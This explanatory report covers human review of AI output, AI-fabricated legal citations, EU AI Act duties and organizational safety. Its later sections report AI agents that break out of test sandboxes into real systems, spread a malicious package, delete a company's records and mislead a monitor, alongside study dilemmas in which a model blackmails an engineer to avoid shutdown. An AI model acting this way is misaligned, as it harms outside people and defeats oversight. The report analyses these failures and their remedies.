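Human review can still work well. *For the record*, a review of AI-written medical notes, cites a study in which human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to spot than wrong statements. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The bias was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs, so experiments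 with online volunteers may exaggerate it.

### Fabricated legal citations

In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, runs a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material, mostly false citations. It had 116 cases when Willison wrote about it in May 2025, and 712 by that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it had 2,184, the legal technology company Vaquill reports.

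Penalties rose over the same period. In March 2026, a US appeals court imposed a $30,000 fine and a lawyer in Oregon faced $109,700 in sanctions and costs, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI sanction wave* (2026). The penalties have not stopped the problem, though there might have been more cases without them. Many of those responsible represent themselves and may never have heard of the earlier fines.

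ChatGPT's false citation rate has fallen since the early GPT-3.5 models, but not steadily. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, a brief with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation.

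Growth in use probably explains much of the increase in court cases, but the exact share is unknown. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024 and 207 in 2025, a 15-fold rise. Even if every lawyer had switched from the best GPT-4o version to GPT-5.1, errors per citation would have risen only about fivefold. A tripling of AI use could account for the rest, as could longer briefs, less checking by lawyers, or more checking by courts and opponents.

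The number of filings written with AI would help to separate these explanations, but Charlotin's database does not track it. Detection has probably improved. In September 2025, according to the ABA Journal, a California court refused to award legal fees to a party that had failed to notice its opponent's fake citations. Such rulings encourage lawyers to check each other's work, which raises both the share of fake citations that are caught and the number of recorded cases.

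Software can do part of the checking without getting tired. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 with access to legal databases found every nonexistent case in their test and 97% of mismatched case names. But across all error types, the paper's scores imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, which could cause the same alert fatigue as in hospitals. A court could avoid most false alarms by rejecting only filings that cite cases missing from a complete database, although many opinions are still behind paywalls.

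### When managers relax

Managers can also reduce vigilance after good results by cutting reviewers or checking fewer outputs. Uber, for instance, had halved its test crews before the Tempe crash. A reviewer's attention can recover after a warning, but a company that has dismissed its reviewers has to hire and train new ones.

Smaller samples also make it harder to notice when a model gets worse. Suppose an organization audits 200 outputs a month and finds errors in about 10% of them. A new model lowers the rate to 2%, so the manager cuts the sample to 20 outputs. At that rate, 94% of samples will contain at most one error. If an update brings the rate back to 10%, 39% of samples will still contain at most one, so the manager could easily miss a fivefold increase. The rise in false citations between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 shows that a newer model can make more errors of a particular kind.

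### Keeping reviewers attentive

An organization can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors and counting how many reviewers stop. Airport security uses this method by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers stop 80 of 200 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 33% to 47%, below the 50% needed in the earlier example. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though the evidence is indirect. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent longer on each application when they knew the AI was less accurate. The organization has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss.

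Rotating manual work means staff regularly do the task without AI. Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend this for colonoscopy. The Polish doctors still performed some examinations without AI after it was introduced, but their detection rate fell. Unaided practice may therefore need to be frequent, or to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

A minimum audit rate prevents managers from reducing checks to almost nothing after a good year. In Lijo's example, a reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. The count should restart with each new model, because the old results may no longer apply. This statistical argument for audits does not show that organizations with a minimum rate have fewer incidents.

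The design of the review also affects how well people catch AI errors. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when each correction took extra effort. But prompts to think critically can backfire. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), prompts about an AI plan's assumptions more than halved the odds that users correctly judged whether the AI's work contained errors.

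### Removing the human reviewer

If people add little to a good model, removing them from the decision may be safer than trying to keep them alert. Dell'Acqua's better AI was right about 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a similar result in medicine, where access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

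The basic harm equation doesn't account for this because it leaves out the right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones. Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but also wrongly change 1% of its correct answers. The final error rate is 1.2% plus 0.98%, or about 2.2%, slightly higher than the 2% without reviewers.

An organization should still compare the model alone with the model and reviewer together on its own cases before removing reviewers. It should also consider how severe the errors are, since a reviewer who introduces mistakes in some easy cases may be worth keeping if they prevent a few deaths. Even after removing routine review, it needs audits to detect new kinds of failure. Depending on human supervision without keeping people attentive can be the worst choice, as with Autopilot, which needed drivers to supervise it but allowed many of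 them to stop watching.

Another option is to let the model decide the cases it handles reliably and send the rest to people, who may do better without seeing the model's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions on which the AI had low confidence. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they still adopted it 61% of the time. The researchers did not find the same over-reliance when participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

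## Quality management and accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

From December 2027, employers in the European Union that use AI to screen job applicants will generally have to assign a competent person to oversee it, however accurate the model is. This duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and requires both model fixes and organizational safety management for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

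### The duties of providers and deployers

The European Commission's website sets out the current text of the Act article by article. Six articles matter most for preventing repeat incidents:

- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: under *Article 15*, providers must design systems that reach an "appropriate" level of each and perform consistently throughout their life. If a system keeps learning after sale, they must also limit feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool that learns only from the people it selected would never find out that someone it rejected could do the job.
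- Risk management: Article 9 requires providers to look for foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and to take account of data collected after sale. Remedies follow the order of the hierarchy of controls, starting with safer design, according to a summary by the software company Securiti. Providers also have to test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance, as the text published by activeMind.legal specifies.
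- Quality management: *Article 17* lists 13 parts of a provider's quality management system. They include testing, data management, control of changes to the system, and a written account of which managers and staff are responsible for what.
- Use: under *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They also have to enter relevant and representative data, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.
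- Monitoring after sale: Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, the law firm CMS explains.
- Incident reports: under *Article 73*, providers must report serious incidents to national authorities, investigate them and take corrective action.

The deadline for a report depends on the harm.

| Serious incident | Latest date for the report, after the provider or deployer learns of the incident |
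|---|---|
| Widespread infringement of people's rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) describes Article 9 as a backup to the Act's specific requirements, such as the one on accuracy. Lawmakers assumed that some risks would remain even if a provider met those requirements, so they also required providers to look for and reduce the remaining risks.

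### A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants

Suppose these duties already apply, and a software company sells a hiring tool to retailers across the EU. The tool has learned to mark down applicants with gaps in their employment, so it rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men.

1. Detection: each retailer has to monitor the tool. Over six months, one retailer has 30 qualified male applicants and 30 qualified female ones. A recruiter who rechecks the rejections finds that the tool turned away 6 of the men and 12 of the women, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The provider could pool the results of 50 such retailers and find that the tool had rejected 300 of 1,500 men and 600 of 1,500 women, which chance cannot plausibly explain.
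2. Suspension: once a retailer has reason to think that the tool threatens applicants' fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using it. It must also tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.
3. Reporting: rejecting a qualified person is not in itself a serious incident, but sex discrimination that breaches EU law is. The provider has at most 15 days to report it, or two if it is a widespread infringement. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the Act's definition of that term, which covers unlawful acts that harm the collective interests of individuals. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects the Commission to interpret the reporting duty broadly.
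4. Investigation: the provider has to look for the cause without delay. Before it alters the tool in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, it must inform the authorities. Suspending the tool protects applicants in the meantime without destroying evidence.
5. Correction: *Article 20* requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply with the Act.

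The cause determines what has to change and who has to change it.

| Cause | Who must act | Relevant articles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model penalizes career gaps | Provider | 15 and 20 | A corrected model, or withdrawal |
| The provider never compared results for men and women before release | Provider | 9 and 17 | A new release test, with a named person responsible for it |
| A retailer's application form leaves out part-time jobs, which creates false gaps | Retailer | 26 | Complete application data |
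| Recruiters confirm every rejection without reading the application | Retailer | 26 | Trained reviewers with the authority to overrule the tool |

Several of these causes may be present at once. If the provider retrains the model but still does not compare results for men and women, a later version could discriminate again without anyone noticing before release.

The reporting duty has gaps. If the tool rejected qualified men and women equally often, the provider would probably have nothing to report, although just as many people might miss out on a job. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that the Act's definition of a serious incident primarily covers actual harm and leaves out near misses. If recruiters caught every wrongful rejection in time, the authorities might not receive an incident report, though the retailer might still have to warn them of the risk.

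Checking for ethnic bias is harder than checking for gender bias because EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. An amendment adopted in July 2026 lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

### Why the Act sets no accuracy figure

According to Recital 74, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, the right level of accuracy depends on a system's purpose and the state of the art. A hiring tool and a medical device do not need the same level of accuracy, and a single minimum level could even favor the worse product.

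A legal minimum of 90% accuracy could allow a useless tool and ban a useful one. If 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are qualified, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate because it is right about the other 9,000. A tool that selects 900 of the qualified applicants and wrongly selects 1,350 unqualified ones is more useful, but it is only 85.5% accurate.

Leaving out a figure is therefore sensible, but it lets providers choose the metrics and thresholds for their own tests. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used. The provider of the first tool could truthfully declare an accuracy of 90%. An authority could still object that this level was not appropriate, but without an agreed benchmark it would have to argue each case separately. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. A technical standard could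 help by requiring providers of hiring tools to report the share of qualified applicants the tools reject, separately for each group.

### The standard on quality management

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management procedures for AI providers and does not set accuracy levels. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies to every sector.

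EN 18286 is voluntary, but once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 18286 gained this status on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The presumption covers the provider's procedures, so a provider can follow the standard and still sell an inaccurate model.

The standard affects how providers make model fixes. According to VDE, a German engineering association, a 2025 draft required providers to document and control planned changes to systems that keep learning. The draft also made top management responsible for the quality system.

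Other standards for the Act have taken longer. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to finish them by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts.

There is also disagreement about who should write these standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, expect standards bodies to considerably influence how much risk is acceptable in practice. They want regulators and affected people to have more say in this decision, which is partly a value judgment. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the process is. Consumers had some representation through the organization ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from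 the beginning.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk duties for uses such as hiring were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now begin on August 2, 2028. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

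The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. However, those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define such systems. Providers of hiring tools therefore probably will not have to report incidents under the Act before December 2027.

The Omnibus also weakened one organizational measure. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level.

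Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their providers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This could discourage model fixes, because a provider that redesigned a biased hiring tool would have to meet all the high-risk duties, which it could avoid by leaving the tool alone. Discrimination law applies either way, but it does not require the same testing and records.

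### Rules in California and New York

Incident reporting laws in California and New York concentrate on the most capable models and the most severe harms. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues list:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and this leads to death or injury
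- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act tied its definition to a threshold of critical harm, either 100 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage.

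The biased hiring tool would not count as an incident under either state law. But both laws cover deception by a model before anyone is harmed, while the EU's definition of a serious incident generally does not.

### Box-ticking and traceable failures

Companies might respond to the EU's process duties by producing documents instead of making their systems safer. Medical devices are the closest precedent, because EU law has long required their makers to manage risks systematically and the first draft of the AI Act borrowed some of its wording from those rules.

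The rules required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe how the Commission objected in 2010 to a standard that let makers consider cost when deciding whether a risk was low enough. After the standard changed, the industry group for organizations that certify devices reported uncertainty about when makers could stop reducing a risk. Some consultants advised companies to record the economic side of their decisions in a separate document. In companies that followed this advice, the official file would no longer show how managers had really decided.

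The AI Act now requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a standard that also doesn't mention cost, so AI companies may be tempted to do the same. Self-assessment adds to the danger, because outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses the Act lists as high-risk. The provider of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own compliance.

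The medical device history provides evidence about paperwork, but Fraser and Bello y Villarino do not measure whether patients were harmed more or less. Better data on outcomes come from other fields, and the results are mixed. Certified safety management systems appear to have reduced workplace injuries, but surgical checklist records in Copenhagen greatly overstated how much of the checklist staff had done aloud.

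The best argument for process duties is that they make failures traceable. Sidhu and colleagues note that investigators may need organizational records, such as design changes and approvals, as well as technical logs. For example, xAI and Elon Musk gave three different explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. An outside investigator could have tested those explanations with a dated record of every change and a preserved copy of the system. The hiring tool's release records would show whether the provider had never compared results for men and women, or had seen the gap and released the tool anyway. In the first case, the provider would need a new test. In the second, it would need someone with the authority to stop a release.

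This is a strong argument for logs, change records and named responsibilities, but not for every document a quality system can generate. Even useful records may be deleted too soon. Deployers can generally delete logs after six months, and in the example, six months of data from one retailer were too sparse to reveal the discrimination.

Authorities can discourage box-ticking by testing products as well as reading files. For the hiring tool, they could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for a career gap, then compare the results with the provider's records.

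## Organizational safety and highly capable AI

The EU's process duties assume that a provider can find hazards, learn from failures and correct them in time. Safety management systems make the same assumption. They developed around machines such as aircraft and chemical plants, and they work best under four conditions:

- People understand the hazards well enough to look for them.
- Failures are small enough to survive and learn from.
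- There is time to respond before a failure becomes a disaster.
- The hazard does not react to the safeguards.

Highly capable AI may not meet these conditions. Even for older technologies, researchers disagree about how far good organization can prevent disasters.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their staff are. The parts of these systems interact in ways nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes spread slowly. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Kroll and colleagues explain that an accident in such a plant is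 "normal" in that failure is one of the system's available behaviors. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that ran dangerous technology with few serious accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organizations" treated small errors as warnings, trained constantly and kept backups. In an emergency, they let the person who knew most about the problem decide, regardless of rank.

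Both theories are hard to test. Perrow's theory can explain almost any accident afterward. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good safety records, and some of those organizations may have been lucky. Scott Sagan compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near misses with US nuclear weapons. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder that was probably a bear. The alarm set off the wrong signal at a Wisconsin base, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them. Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow, although none of the near misses led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

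An AI company that followed the Berkeley research would prioritize better training, reporting and backups. One that followed Perrow would instead cut connections between its systems, slow the systems down, or decide not to build some of them.

### How Claude models entered real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an analysis of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. The safeguards that normally stop Claude from carrying out cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests.

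| Model | What it did | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | The repository removed the package in less than an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | The model lost access to the company's system |
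| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | The model stopped after recognizing that the system was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abandon an impossible task, could not because of another misconfiguration, and broke into an unrelated system | The run reached its processing limit |

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It then considered them closer to operational failures, because the models often treated the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. They had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had recklessly pursued the task despite possible harm.

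Anthropic's researchers reached this view partly by rerunning the models from key moments with altered information. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was forbidden cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Mythos 5 was less responsive and stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

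A sealed test environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a clear instruction would probably have prevented the one involving Opus 4.7. But this kind of harm can also occur without a misconfiguration. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

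### Testing the four assumptions

Developers only partly understand the hazards of advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no stable scientific consensus on managing its risks because the technology changes so fast. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its models, but it had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about what was real.

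The failure was also easy to miss. The three incidents in the July review involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. Yet when Anthropic later recreated the conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Identifying the right situation to test would therefore have helped more than running more of the usual tests.

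The failures so far have been small enough to learn from. Anthropic notified the affected organizations and found no sign that the models coordinated or pursued goals of their own. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing worse. But its first search had missed one of the four incidents, and a more capable model could do irreversible damage the first time it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related dilemma for governments, which arises because AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly.

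The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which left time to respond, but nobody was watching closely enough to do so. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after tests had ended. Once Mythos 5 published its package, however, 15 systems installed it in less than an hour. In Perrow's terms, the test became tightly coupled when the model reached the internet.

The assumption that fits AI worst is that hazards don't react to safeguards. Unlike the faulty sensor that gave a false reading on the 737 MAX, an AI agent can try another approach after a safeguard stops it. Its explanations can also mislead the people who check its work. Anthropic found that the model's mistaken reasoning misled one of its monitors, which would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident as a result. A model can mislead without setting out to deceive, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence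 in any of the four incidents.

### Remedies and later test results

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes most of the remedies. The company paused outside security tests of unreleased models until new rules were in place, and changed its procedures and software.

| Remedy | Kind | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Testers check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation | Organizational | An internet connection left open by mistake |
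| Testers confirm that every task has a solution | Organizational | Models that look elsewhere when a task is impossible |
| Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed | Organizational | Unclear permission |
| Software blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the task and alerts a person | Model fix (guardrail) | Review that comes too late |
| Developers reward models for stopping when they meet a legitimate obstacle | Model fix (retraining) | Recklessness and biased reasoning |

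Anthropic then compared eight models in two kinds of simulation. One recreated the security exercise. The other gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete without trying to cross the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
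| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the security exercise, which makes the improvement there look larger. In that exercise, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 had higher rates of bad behavior than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The sandbox results show a clearer improvement over older models. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates do not predict how often it happens in ordinary use.

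Anthropic reported further progress with Mythos 5.2 in November, as Kovacs (2026) describes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes what appears to be the test behind the 3.1% figure. Recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, so the 3.1% does not mean that the model almost always stays inside. Once outside, however, they were much less likely than earlier models to misbehave. Companies can also add safeguards when they deploy a model, such as telling it the sandbox's rules and checking its actions before they run. These measures reduced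 reaching outside by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of 30% to 1.2%.

Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, which makes results like these harder to interpret, as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The results also come from simulations, and no one has shown that real incidents have become rarer. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity.

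### How far retraining carries over

Retraining prevents the next incident only if it also changes the model's behavior in situations the developer did not foresee. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in a test of misbehavior. Its rate of misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much material.

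The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Using about one twenty-eighth as much material, this worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

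The difference between the two kinds of training mattered most outside the original test. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score in an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, showed the same problem. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

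A developer that trains a model on its own test can no longer rely on that test to detect the problem, because a good score is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Companies that turn incidents into release tests therefore need to keep some test cases out of training.

*Teaching Claude Why* evaluated its methods on older models with Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had been using these methods to improve models since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still attacked real systems. Teaching models reasons generalized further than teaching them examples, but not far enough to cover an impossible security exercise.

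Later experiments suggest that broader training can help. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of tasks that reward appropriate restraint. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same starting version. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on what they had read earlier about their intended behavior. A retraining method that works on one model may therefore have a different effect on another.

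### Decisions to delay or cancel models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, restarting one on August 28 under stricter requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted it did not need to slow down.

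In September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at completing long tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had done and more likely to exceed what the user had authorized (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had overruled its expert testers' doubts during the sycophancy failure of 2025, but this time it withheld a more capable model because of safety results, shortly before the planned launch. This is good evidence that the company's safety staff can now block a release, though nobody can know how much harm GPT-6.1 would have caused.

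Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and a delay at one company does not stop its competitors. The main benefit will therefore have to come from the security and alignment improvements Anthropic makes during those weeks.

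Some employees have concluded that they cannot change AI companies from within. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening controls and that it slows down when necessary. Resignations can alert the public and regulators, but they also remove the people most likely to object to the next risky decision. Resignations do not show how often managers ignore warnings, because employees whose managers act on their warnings have less reason to leave.

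### Outside audits and safety cases

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgment only if they see more than the company's own summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers belong to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR has since gained employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. For its investigation of the four security-test incidents, METR can also see transcripts and interview staff, who may share confidential information. This access should make errors in Anthropic's account easier to find, and it could become a model for the outside audits that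 six AI companies have promised the White House.

An auditor also needs a clear claim to check, which a safety case can provide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. For a security test, the main claim might be that the model cannot harm anyone outside the test. Supporting claims would be that the environment is sealed, that a monitor will stop an escape, and that the model will stop if it finds an opening. Each claim would need its own evidence, and staff would have to revise the case whenever the model or the environment changed.

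Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for relying too much on tests at the time of deployment. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made while designing it, as well as by whether it crashes in tests. By that standard, a safety case for Mythos 5 would have had to justify leaving out some of its alignment training. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms a decision managers have already made.

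### Containment, alignment or both

The best argument for relying on organizational safety is that sealed environments would have prevented all four Claude incidents, whatever the models' reasoning. Companies can also contain a model without fully understanding why it misbehaves, and Anthropic still lacks that understanding for Mythos 5. Ross McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* argues that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of containment, and that decades-old security fundamentals still determine the outcome. On this view, companies can use an untrustworthy model safely if they limit its access, monitor it and stop it when necessary, much as laboratories handle dangerous viruses.

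The strongest argument for alignment is that containment has to work every time, against systems that are getting better at finding flaws. OpenAI's test environment was sealed, and its models still got out. Isolation also makes agents less useful, because customers want them to use the internet, email and company databases. Even if a developer has excellent controls, some of its customers will not. A well-aligned model would not exploit a flaw it found, wherever it was running.

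The evidence so far best supports a third view, that model fixes and organizational safety depend on each other. Organizations determine how well-aligned their models are. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without several tasks meant to teach restraint. Employees had found it more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Its staff had also dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

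Containment, in turn, depends on how the model behaves. Suppose a test environment is accidentally open in one run in 1,000, the model then acts harmfully 33% of the time, and a monitor misses 10% of those cases. Harm would occur in 33 of every million runs. Retraining that cut harmful behavior from 33% to 3% would reduce that number to three. But if the original model's reasoning also misled the monitor into missing half the cases, the number would rise from 33 to 165. A company that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards to estimate risk needs evidence that the same model behavior does not defeat several of them.

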